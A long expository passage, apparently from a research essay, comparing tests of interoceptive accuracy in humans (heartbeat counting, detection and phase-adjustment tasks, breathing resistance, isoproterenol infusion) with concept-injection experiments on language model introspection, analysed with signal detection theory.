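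The weak point is the assumption that everyone feels the beat about 200 milliseconds after the R-wave. Early researchers chose a delay of about 128 milliseconds because they thought the pulse took that long to reach the neck, where they assumed people felt it. Later experiments found that people on average judge tones to be in time with the beat when they come 100 to 300 milliseconds after the R-wave. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments Suggest the Two‐Alternative Heartbeat Detection Task* (Adams, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that individuals vary from 0 to 400 milliseconds. Someone who feels the beat late may hear neither series of tones as matching it.

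### Six delays instead of two

Six-delay tasks avoid this assumption by playing tones 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 milliseconds after the R-wave. Ring and Brener gave each participant 20 trials at every delay. If a person feels nothing, their "in time" answers should be spread about evenly over the six delays. A chi-square test checks whether the actual spread is more uneven than chance would produce:

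$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{(O_i - E)^2}{E},$$

where $O_i$ is the number of "in time" answers at each delay and $E$ is their average. A value above 11.1 classifies the person as a heartbeat detector at the usual 5% level. The table applies this test to four imaginary people, and shows the d′ each would get if the experimenter had used only the delays of 200 and 500 milliseconds.

| When the person feels the beat | "In time" answers out of 20, at 0 / 100 / 200 / 300 / 400 / 500 ms | $\chi^2$ | Two-choice $d'$ |
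|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 ms | 5 / 12 / 18 / 12 / 5 / 2 | 20.0 | 2.56 |
| About 350 ms | 2 / 2 / 8 / 17 / 17 / 8 | 25.3 | 0 |
| About 400 ms | 2 / 2 / 5 / 12 / 18 / 12 | 24.9 | −0.93 |
| Never | 9 / 8 / 10 / 9 / 10 / 8 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The first three people all feel their hearts clearly, but only one of them passes the two-choice task. The person who feels the beat at 350 milliseconds scores lower than the one who feels nothing. A negative d′ is still some evidence of perception, because a guesser would rarely prefer the "wrong" series consistently. Real participants also get negative scores. Adams and colleagues cite an experiment in which d′ ranged from 4.48 to −4.48, yet most researchers count only positive values as a sign of perception.

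In 1993, Brener and colleagues compared three versions of the task. They classed 54% of participants as perceivers when the experimenter chose one of six delays on each trial, 50% when participants picked the best of six, and 33% in the two-choice task. Looser criteria in the six-delay versions could explain the gap, but Adams and colleagues consider differences in timing more plausible. The numbers are small (33% was eight people out of 24), and later studies with six delays found that only 19 to 32% of participants were detectors.

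Six-delay tasks also have drawbacks. They need over 100 trials and can take an hour, so a participant may fail from boredom. The delays stop at 500 milliseconds, so they don't cover the full 857 milliseconds between beats of a heart beating 70 times a minute. Some researchers also think attending to the heart and to tones at once is too difficult. Ring and Brener reply that people can tell whether a sound and a light coincide to within about 20 milliseconds, though a faint heartbeat is presumably harder to time than a flash.

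### Turning a dial until the tones fit

The Phase Adjustment Task lets the participant choose the delay between heartbeat and tone. A person rests a finger on a phone's camera, which detects the pulse from changes in color, and the phone plays tones at the same rate. The person turns an on-screen dial to move the tones earlier or later, anywhere in the heart's cycle, until they seem to match the heartbeat. Each of the 20 trials starts at a random delay, and the phone also rotates the dial's zero point, so a person can't do well by always turning the dial to the same position.

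The score measures how consistent the settings are. If the participant leaves the tones $d_j$ milliseconds after the pulse on trial $j$, and the time between beats is $p_j$, then

$$R = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\,i\,2\pi d_j/p_j}\right|.$$

Each setting becomes an arrow on a clock face, where one full turn is one heartbeat, and $R$ is the length of the average arrow. $R$ is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they are spread evenly around the clock. Someone who always settles on 400 milliseconds therefore gets the same score as someone who always settles on 50. Researchers set the pass mark at the score that random settings exceed only 5% of the time, which is roughly 0.42 for 17 trials.

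Adams and colleagues pooled results from 381 people, of whom 55 (14%) passed. Some of the 55 probably passed by chance. If 5% of people who feel nothing pass, that would account for about 17 of them, and perhaps more, because participants could pass on either of two scores. One score measures whether the delay is constant in milliseconds, and the other whether it is a constant proportion of the time between beats. Forty-three people kept to a constant delay, and Adams and colleagues compared their settings with the tones that a two-choice task would have played. The phone detects the pulse when it reaches the finger, so they used the delays from studies with finger sensors, which are 0 milliseconds for "in time" and 300 for "out of time".

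Nobody knows exactly how large a mismatch between tone and heartbeat people can notice, so the researchers tried three tolerances. The last column shows how many settings would match neither series if people with a pulse of 70 had set the dial at random.

| Tolerance | Matched the "in time" tones | Matched the "out of time" tones | Matched neither | Neither, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±50 ms | 0 | 1 | 42 (97.7%) | 77% |
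| ±100 ms | 9 | 5 | 29 (67.4%) | 53% |
| ±150 ms | 14 | 6 | 23 (53.5%) | 30% |

Between 53.5% and 97.7% of these people thus felt the beat at a moment that neither series would have matched, so the two-choice task could classify them as insensitive. Their settings must have clustered at other delays, because random settings from lucky guessers would have matched one of the series more often. People may really feel their hearts at those moments, but a constant lag in the phone's pulse detection or its sound would have the same effect.

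Adams and colleagues did not give the 43 the two-choice task, so the number who would fail it is unknown. Some might answer "out of time" on every trial, as the instructions require. Others might eventually notice that there are only two delays and say "in time" to the closer one, which could earn them a perfect score.

Another difficulty is that people who press a finger against a phone to record their pulse may feel the pulse in their fingertip. The evidence on whether this raises scores is mixed. Hodgetts, Gallicchio and colleagues (2026), in *The Electrocardiogram‐Based Phase Adjustment Task (PAT‐ECG)*, replaced the phone with an electrocardiogram and a physical dial, which removes the pressure on the finger and times each beat much more precisely. They classed 17% of 91 people as perceivers, close to the 14% in the phone studies.

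A person who fails the task may still feel their heartbeat. In a laboratory study, 14% of participants failed a version that replaced the heartbeat with a second series of audible tones. They could hear both series but did not align them consistently. Failing with the heartbeat is reasonable evidence of not feeling it only if the person passes this control task.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

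Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity. Ring and Brener gave 48 students the counting task and a six-delay detection task on separate days, and scores on the two were almost uncorrelated (−.04). Noise is an unlikely explanation, because each test gave fairly consistent results (.67 between two rounds of counting, .60 between the two halves of the detection task). One student with a very clear detection profile scored 0.83 at counting, while another whose detection answers looked random scored 0.88.

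The tasks were more closely related than the correlation suggests. Of the 17 students who scored at least 0.80 at counting, nine passed the chi-square test for detection, compared with four of the other 31. The 0.80 cut-off is arbitrary, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. People who feel their hearts do seem to count well. However, the other eight good counters failed the detection task and, in Ring and Brener's view, must have relied on beliefs.

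*The relationship between heartbeat counting and heartbeat discrimination* (Hickman, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 22 studies that had used both kinds of task, nearly all of them with the two-choice version of the discrimination task. The average correlation between the two scores was .21 (95% confidence interval .13 to .29), so each score accounted for about 4% of the variation in the other. Researchers had often justified using only one task by citing a correlation of .59 reported in 1992, which turned out to be an outlier.

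Many of these studies used only 15 or 20 detection trials, and a person whose long-run accuracy is 70% can easily score between 50% and 90% on 20 trials. That would weaken any correlation. But when Hickman and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 40 trials, or restricted the data in other ways, the correlation stayed between .15 and .24. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the two tasks are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show which is at fault, because a detection task that misses many people who can perceive their heartbeats would correlate poorly even with a perfect test.

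### What should count as accuracy?

A year later, Schulz, Back and colleagues (2021) reached a more favorable conclusion in *On the construct validity of interoceptive accuracy based on heartbeat counting*. They tilted 49 healthy people head-up and head-down on a table, which changes the heart's activity, and tested both counting and detection. Detection scores were the strongest and most stable predictor of counting scores, with a correlation of .42. They took this as support for the counting task.

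Desmedt and colleagues replied that a correlation of .42 is low for two tests of the same ability, and probably overestimates the true correlation. Only two of Hickman's 22 studies had found a correlation as large, and eight results from Schulz's own group averaged .24. With 49 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .16 to .63, so the finding is compatible with Hickman's average. The figure may instead be high because Schulz and colleagues used the strict counting instructions, which reduce guessing and so should bring counting closer to detection.

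The two groups also disagreed about what to measure. Schulz and colleagues define interoceptive accuracy as the correspondence between actual and perceived bodily signals. Desmedt and colleagues object that many things can produce such a correspondence, and that researchers have to decide which count. Everyone excludes taking one's pulse or looking at a smartwatch. Whether to exclude prior knowledge of one's heart rate is more contentious, although Schulz and colleagues apparently wanted to, since they checked whether time estimation explained the scores.

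Signal strength, which the two sides already disagreed about in 2020, is the hardest case. A thin person, or one whose heart is pounding, may feel the beat more easily because the signal is stronger. Researchers can't make everyone's resting heartbeat equally strong, so a detection task can show that someone feels their heartbeat, but not that their perception is keener than that of someone who fails. This matters little for the definition of introspective access, since a report caused by a strong signal still counts as access, but it matters a great deal for comparing people.

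### Measuring the belief on purpose

Beliefs about the heart may also be worth studying for their own sake. Legrand, Nikolova and colleagues (2022), in *The heart rate discrimination task*, designed a test that openly measures them. Participants attend to their heart for five seconds, then hear a series of tones and say whether it is faster or slower than their heart rate. A computer varies the difference $\Delta$ between the two rates and fits a curve to the answers. Leaving aside occasional lapses of attention,

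$$P(\text{"faster"}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\alpha}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The threshold $\alpha$ is the difference at which a person is equally likely to give either answer, so it measures how far they misjudge their heart rate. The value $\beta$ measures their uncertainty. In a control condition, participants compare two series of tones, which requires the same memory and sense of tempo but no perception of the heart.

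Among 223 participants, the average threshold was −7 beats a minute, so a typical person with a pulse of 70 would find tones at 63 a good match. Individual thresholds ranged from −38 to +34. In the control condition, the average error was about one beat a minute. Uncertainty was higher for heartbeats than for tones (15.3 against 9.6), and sensitivity (d′) was lower (1.43 against 2.05).

A person could achieve a d′ of 1.43, which looks like respectable sensitivity, without feeling anything. Suppose a woman's pulse stays near 70 and she always believes it is 63. She answers "faster" whenever the tones exceed 63, so she is wrong only when they fall between 63 and 70. The usual objection doesn't apply to the task because Legrand and colleagues call the result a measure of belief. An experimenter would have to change the heart rate to find out whether sensations contribute to that belief. If they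 do, the threshold should stay the same relative to the new rate.

*Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* provides some evidence about what the older tasks measure. It used a related test in which people also estimate their heart rate. Bias in these estimates correlated with heartbeat counting under the original instructions, but not significantly with counting only felt beats or with a six-delay detection task. We would expect this pattern if the original counting task measures beliefs about heart rate, although the comparisons come from different samples.

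### Signals that the experimenter controls

The cleanest solution is to switch the signal on and off, which is easier with breathing than with the heart. In *Interoception of breathing and its relationship with anxiety*, Harrison, Köchli and colleagues (2021) had people breathe through a mouthpiece. After three normal breaths, the experimenter added either filters that made inhaling slightly harder or a sham that did not. The participant took three more breaths, said whether there had been any resistance, and rated their confidence. The sham trials give a false-alarm rate, and the number of filters a person needs to notice the resistance gives a threshold in physical units.

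The study compared 60 people with low or moderate anxiety. The more anxious group needed a median of four filters to detect the resistance, and the less anxious group needed three. The criterion $c$ did not differ significantly between the groups (0.05 against 0.15). So the more anxious people were less sensitive, and there was no clear sign that they said yes more readily.

But the experimenter can't fully control the sensation by choosing the filter. *Dissociating breathlessness symptoms from mood in asthma* points out that the pressure a filter creates depends on how fast air flows through it. A person who inhales sharply gets a stronger signal from the same filter and may appear more sensitive. Recording pressure and flow at the mouth would help. Breathing also involves muscles that people can feel and control, and *Anterior insular cortex plays a critical role in interoceptive attention*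 acknowledges that people can follow their breath partly through muscle sense and the outer senses. A good score is evidence that a person noticed the resistance, but it doesn't show that they sensed it through their lungs or that they can feel their heart.

For the heart, the nearest equivalent is an infusion of isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline. *The Insular Cortex Dynamically Maps Changes in Cardiorespiratory Interoception* (Hassanpour, Simmons and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which Sahib Khalsa and others at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Oklahoma gave it to 23 healthy people in a brain scanner. Each person received two infusions of saline, two of 1 microgram of the drug and two of 2 micrograms, in random order. Neither they nor the staff knew which was which. Throughout each four-minute scan, participants used a dial to rate the sensations from their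 heart and breathing.

Everyone reported stronger sensations at the higher dose, most people did at the lower dose, and a minority did on saline. People whose hearts sped up more also turned the dial further, but only when they had received the drug. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary people can perceive a change in their hearts, because they had no external clues about which infusion they were getting.

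The infusion test is less useful for measuring differences between people. Everyone passes at 2 micrograms, so that dose cannot rank them, although lower doses might. The protocol in *The effect of meditation on regulation of internal body states* starts at 0.1 micrograms and could in principle find each person's threshold. Each person also receives only two saline infusions, so their false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is too coarse to be useful.

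Isoproterenol acts on receptors in the heart and lungs, so it is less likely than a drug that acts on the brain to directly change how readily people report a sensation. (An injected vector can directly change how readily a language model makes a report.) The drug could still have an indirect effect, because participants tended to feel somewhat more anxious at higher doses, and anxiety might make them report more. It also made them short of breath, so a high dial setting doesn't necessarily mean they felt their heartbeat. Some kept adjusting the dial after their heart rate had settled. They may have been feeling other effects of the drug, or the sensation may have faded more slowly than its cause.

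## When a model says it notices something, is it more than a habit of saying yes?

A researcher can control an injected concept more fully than a drug, because the injection starts and stops at a chosen word and control trials are very easy to run. Lindsey used this advantage to build the best-known test of machine introspection. Most later experiments follow the same procedure, and much of the argument since has been about whether a "yes" means the model noticed anything.

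### The experiment step by step

Lindsey began with 50 randomly chosen words. For each one, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and made a concept vector from the activations at one layer just before the model replied.

In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. After the model's "Ok", he asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector at the same layer, from the line break before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, he added nothing.

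Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The rule about order excludes replies in which the model could have taken the answer from its own text. In one such reply, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, brought up amphitheaters in the next sentence, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

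Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, that was a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and an injection strength of 2. With weaker injections, the model usually detected nothing. With much stronger ones, it talked about the concept without identifying it as foreign, or produced garbled text. At strengths in between, some vectors affected the reply but the model didn't report them. For example, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

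Lindsey also considered that the vector might have made the model more likely to talk about the concept, and that the model said yes because this was the easiest way to bring it up. He therefore changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could still talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

### What zero false alarms in 100 trials means

None of the production models that Lindsey tested reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, but their true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 independent trials is $(1-p)^{100}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03. Zero errors in 100 trials therefore puts an upper bound of roughly 3% on the true rate with 95% confidence, as Ferrara notes.

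The difference affects the sensitivity estimate, $d'$. With a hit rate of 20% and the usual correction for zero false alarms, $d'$ is about 1.74. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, $d'$ would be 1.04. Both values are well above zero, and both slightly underestimate how well the model detects a concept, because Lindsey counted a hit only if the model also named the concept correctly.

The 3% also allows only for chance, and only with the same prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey advised on, found no false alarms in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B when the trial number in the prompt was between 1 and 10. Some other numbers produced false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model report a thought about apples. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) showed the same model pictures and asked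 it about injected thoughts. The model almost never gave a false alarm with the standard prompt, but with one paraphrase it reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects when there was none, and named things like "loyalty" for a dog.

### Repetitions on other models

Several groups have found the same pattern in open models. The figures below are not strictly comparable because the groups used different concepts, strengths and graders.

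| Model | Study | Said yes when injected | Said yes and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | not separated | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, blank image | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |
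| Qwen3-VL-8B, blank image | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 |

Zero in 30 is compatible with a true rate of 9.5%, and zero in 50 with 5.8%, so the Gemma result is the firmest. Gemma also named 33% of the concepts that played no part in choosing the layer and strength, compared with 38% of those that did, so picking the best setting raised its score only a little.

The result is far from universal. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six models that accept images, and only Gemma reliably named injected concepts. When nothing was injected, InternVL3.5-8B still reported an injected thought for all 150 pictures of objects, though never for a blank gray image.

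There is no comparable published figure for the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no concept injection test.

### Does the injection itself produce the yes?

To look for a bias that the injection itself causes, Hahami and colleagues measured the gap $g$ between the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave to "YES" and to "NO" before answering. If the model chooses only between these two words, then

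$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

Without an injection, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit was −3.96, which gave the model about a 2% chance of answering "yes". At the setting where detection looked best, the injection raised this difference by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for factual questions whose answer is plainly no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at .999.

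Detection looked nearly perfect at this setting (97.3%) because the researchers counted a trial as detected whenever the gap rose above its usual level. But −3.96 plus 3.19 is −0.77, so on average the model still favored "NO". The average shift was also towards "YES" only in early layers. From layer 8 onwards, it was slightly towards "NO", again by the same amount for both kinds of question.

Three members of the same group later reported similar statistics but drew the opposite conclusion. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) asks whether 1+1=3 as its control question. It again reports a correlation of .999, with an average control signal of −0.006, and concludes that there is no general bias towards yes. The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because it means that the answers to both questions moved together. The −0.006 would support it if it described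 the control question alone, but it is almost identical to the earlier study's *difference* between the two questions, and a difference of zero is the evidence for the bias.

Lindsey had checked for this in Opus 4.1 by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers no to, and found no increase in yes answers. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, objects that counting answers can hide a shift in the underlying scores. The numbers from Llama show how large the hidden shift could be. The second row is for a hypothetical question on which the model starts out much surer of its answer.

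| Question | Gap without injection | Chance of yes | Gap with injection | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an injected thought? | −3.96 | 1.9% | −0.77 | 32% |
| Is some obvious falsehood true? | −8 | 0.03% | −4.78 | 0.8% |

The injection shifts the gap by about the same amount on both questions, but counting answers would show a large effect on the first and none on the second. The first row alone gives a $d'$ of 1.6, close to the figure for Opus 4.1, and such a model would have a 15% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 control trials. Lindsey reports answers rather than gaps, so his control makes a strong general bias unlikely in Claude but doesn't exclude a moderate one.

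Sridharan measured the gaps in 14 open models from five families. On average, the injection moved the gap for the detection question no further than the gaps for the factual ones (a difference of 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16), but individual models ranged from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. In nearly all cases, the further a question's gap was from zero to begin with, the more the injection pulled it back towards zero. When Sridharan asked questions with an obvious "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, several models moved towards "NO". On this account, the injection weakens a model's default answer, whether that is yes or no. This looks like a habit of saying yes because the experiments mostly ask questions whose default answer is no.

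The results for individual models did not fit the rule neatly. Sridharan also reversed the detection question, asking whether the trial was a control with no injection. A model that noticed the injection should then move towards "NO", but Qwen-14B moved strongly towards "YES", and Sridharan had no firm explanation for this.

### Questions that resemble the real one

Lederman and Mahowald also looked at the scores in Qwen3-235B at the layers between the injection and the output. Injection raised the odds of "yes" on the question about injected thoughts and lowered them on questions where the answer was obviously no. That is good evidence against a general push towards "yes" in this model.

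They then tried questions closer to the original. They kept the setting of an experimenter manipulating a network, but asked whether *another* model had received an injection, whether the model now felt as though it had hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the injected model said yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its self-reports at those layers are not evidence that it detected the injection. Even at layer 30, one of the better ones, the strongest injection led the model to say it felt as though it had hands on 29% of trials and to say yes about the cow on 16.3% of coherent trials.

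These rates are better estimates of the false-alarm rate than 0 of 30 because they come from a model with an altered state. Using them greatly changes $d'$ at layer 30, where the detection rate was 53.9%.

| What counts as a false alarm | Rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on control trials without injection | 0 of 30 | 2.24 |
| Yes to the cow, with injection | 16.3% | 1.08 |
| Yes to having hands, with injection | 29% | 0.65 |

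This calculation is rough, because the 53.9% is an average over several strengths and the other two rates come from the strongest one. Some sensitivity remains in every row, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real at the better layers. But most of the apparent sensitivity disappears once the injection is present on both sides of the comparison. An ordinary factual question would not have revealed this, because the bias depended on the setting that these questions shared with the original one.

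Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no such problem in Gemma, where an injection never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 factual questions. Concept vectors produced a report on 44.7% of trials, while random vectors of the same relative strength never did, so not every disturbance produces a report. Similarly, Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much stronger before Opus 4.1 reported them, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. However, random vectors may simply disrupt the later layers less, because they don't point in directions those layers normally use.

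### Asking about the wrong concept

According to Sridharan, a model that says yes only because of a bias could still name the right concept, because the vector remains active while the model writes. Once the reply reaches "the injected thought is about", the vector makes its own concept the most likely next word.

The concept-mismatch test tries to separate introspection from a habit of saying yes. The prompt asks whether the model detected an injected thought about a specific concept, such as oceans. On some trials the researcher has injected that concept, on others a very different one, such as masquerades, and on the rest nothing. A model that can read the content of its own state should say yes mainly when the concepts match. Sridharan tested 14 models with 50 concepts, pairing each concept with the five least similar ones. None of the models showed a statistically significant difference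 between matching and mismatched concepts.

The idea was not entirely new. In the discussion of Morris and Plunkett's *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), a comment had already proposed naming a concept other than the injected one, on the reasoning that this would tempt a model that was making things up to say no. The same discussion described Lindsey's control questions as decent evidence for his interpretation, while urging caution about so blunt a tool. ("Causal bypassing" means that the intervention produces a correct report by a route that doesn't pass through the state being reported.)

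The mismatch result is fairly strong evidence that the yes answers in these models don't depend on which concept is present. It is weaker evidence that the models notice nothing, because a model that can tell that something is odd, but not what, might reasonably say yes to "oceans" when the thought was about masquerades. Sridharan tested seven layers and five strengths. If the comparison averages over all of them, as the test with reversed questions does, an effect that appears at only one layer could easily be missed. Sridharan tested no Claude models and accepts that the results don't show that language models are incapable of introspection.

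The sharpest reply came from a researcher whose team injects a concept earlier in the conversation and switches it off before the model answers. If the model can still name the concept, an active vector can't be supplying the word. The researcher also attributed much of the noise in Sridharan's scores to the active vector. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it applies equally to Lindsey, who left the vector on while the model answered. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the concept correctly much less often, as Sridharan's explanation predicts.

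Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation another way, by leaving the vector on but asking Gemma only for the main object in the picture and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the injected concept on 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts (counting only the exact word). So an active vector is not enough to make Gemma name the concept. In contrast, all three Qwen models in the study named the concept *less* often when asked about injected thoughts. Sridharan's account may well be right for the Qwen models and wrong for Gemma.

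### How training sets the threshold for reporting

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on example answers, and usually also on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Lindsey found that base models often claimed injected thoughts on control trials, and that none did better than chance. Macar and colleagues investigated where the change between base models and chatbots comes from.

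The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials, depending on the strength. Its $d'$ is about zero, or very slightly negative, and its criterion is about 0.2. The finished model said yes on no control trials and, at a strength of 4, on about 38% of injection trials. A stricter threshold alone can't explain this difference, because without sensitivity the hit and false-alarm rates would be equal at any threshold. By this measure, later training makes the model more sensitive as well as more cautious.

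To find the responsible stage, the researchers used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a version from each step of training. Training on example answers left the model saying yes more often without an injection than with one. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Macar and colleagues then repeated this step with 5,000 pairs and varied it:

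| Training added to the earlier version | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs, as usual | +14.4 points |
| Pairs with better and worse shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| Only the better answers, as examples | −13.5 |
| Pairs with better and worse swapped | −21.8 |

The subject of the pairs mattered little. Pairs about mathematics alone produced some of the effect, and so did pairs about code or pairs in other languages. The researchers don't know why learning from contrasts has this effect.

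The negative numbers may simply result from how replies were graded. The grader counted incoherent replies as "no", and an injection makes replies less coherent. It can therefore lower the hit rate of a model that says yes indiscriminately without changing its false alarm rate.

Base models may also be more sensitive than their answers suggest. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which had received no preference training, picked out which of nine sentences had received an injection 89.6% of the time, with chance at 11.1%. The researchers caution that they did not test yes-or-no detection. Their injections were also very different, entering at the first layer with four times the size of a typical activation. When the injections entered at a slightly later layer, the score was 37.7%. Still, a base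 model evidently has some information about an injection, and it may learn only later to use that information in answering yes or no.

Macar and colleagues found components in the finished Gemma model that they call gates. These promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. An injection activates many other components, each responding weakly to some kind of change, and together they reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into runs without an injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The base model largely lacks this mechanism.

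Macar and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple bias towards yes. They also point out that two opposite vectors can both produce a detection, which happened in 23.3% of pairs built from easily detected concepts. If detection depended on how far a vector pointed in a "yes" direction, the opposite vector should push towards "no". This argument is weaker against Sridharan's version of the objection, in which a disturbance in any direction weakens a confident "no". The injection might cause that weakening by turning down a gate that produces "No" by default. The gates show how the injection leads to a yes, but not whether the model represents its own state in the process.

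### How much of a gain is a lower threshold?

Training chatbots to decline some requests may also teach them to deny having thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's general tendency to decline and repeated the test at a strength of 2. The hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers describe the ability as underelicited, meaning the model has more of it than its ordinary answers show.

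Signal detection theory can show how much of the rise comes from a lower threshold. After the change, $z(H) = 0.35$ and $z(F) = -1.45$, so $d'$ is 1.81 and the criterion is 0.55. Before the change, $z(H)$ was −1.24, but the false-alarm rate was zero, so $z(F)$ depends on the number of control trials. The hit rates are reliable because the standard procedure used 100 trials for each of 500 concepts. A false-alarm rate of 7.3% requires at least 41 control trials (three false alarms in 41). The table applies the usual correction to both false-alarm rates. Its last column shows the hit rate the model would have reached if only its threshold had changed.

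| Control trials | $d'$ before | $d'$ after | $c$ before | $c$ after | Hits from the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1.02 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 0.54 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 0.55 | 73% |

With 100 control trials, the lower threshold accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained, and better sensitivity for the other 17. With 1,000, the threshold alone would have produced *more* hits than the model achieved, so its sensitivity must have fallen. The break-even point is at about 425 trials. The criterion drops by more than 1.2 standard deviations in every row, so the model certainly became readier to report. Whether it also became better at telling injection trials from control trials is unclear. (In a follow-up on five models, Macar and colleagues used 500 injection trials but only 10 control trials for each setting, and zero in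 10 is compatible with a true rate of 26%.)

As with any $d'$ from injection trials, these figures may include a push towards yes that the injection itself causes.

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that stays in the model permanently and helps it report injections correctly. Detection rose by 74.7 points on 100 concepts that were not in the training, with no false alarms. A lower threshold alone could produce this result only if the false-alarm rate had been tiny to begin with, so a real gain in sensitivity seems more likely. However, the vector was trained on thousands of examples of the very answers that count as correct on the test.

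A high threshold could also affect tests of newer models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 often says it cannot introspect reliably, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 5* puts the figure at 97%. Mythos 5.1 often adds that it may describe itself positively only because of its training. These caveats are sensible, but a model that has learned to give them may also need more evidence before it reports an injected thought. A low hit rate would then be weak evidence of what the model can detect.

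## Could the answer have been worked out without looking inside?

A respondent with a good $d'$ is reacting to something that differs between signal and control trials, but it need not be an internal state. Psychologists have a simple way to check, which is to ask an outsider. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, discusses experiments in which the researchers knew what had influenced people's choices. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

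Nisbett and Wilson also asked observers, who were given only a description of the situation, what would influence a person in it. The observers and the subjects did about equally badly. If the subjects had been able to observe their own reasons, they should have done better than the observers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same everyday beliefs about why people do things.

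This comparison suits language models well because a researcher can give the outsider exactly the text that the tested model saw. The outsider can be another model or a small classifier. A weak outsider makes ordinary inference look like access to internal states, while one that is too similar to the tested model can make real access hard to detect.

### Predicting one's own behavior

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on such questions, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behavior. The first model still predicted its own behavior better than the second model did, which the researchers took as evidence of privileged access.

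Everyone in this experiment could see the prompt, so the text alone doesn't explain the difference. Binder and colleagues themselves point out that a model could succeed by simulation, working out the answer it would give and then reading off the second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. They don't count it as introspection in their stronger sense, since the model needs no representation of its own states. (Someone who silently sings a song to find its tenth word is doing much the same.)

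Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Two models that learned from different data differ in many ways, so the second may be a poor stand-in for the first. A model could predict its own behavior better than another model does just because it is more similar to itself.

They therefore looked for outsiders that were almost identical to the tested model. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers with which training began. The subject was grammar, because a model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and researchers can measure those without asking it anything. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, only one of them grammatical, the model's preference is

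$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The researchers then asked the model in words which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other ($\Delta_{\text{meta}}$). If a model consults its own probabilities, its answers should follow its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than they follow that of a very similar model.

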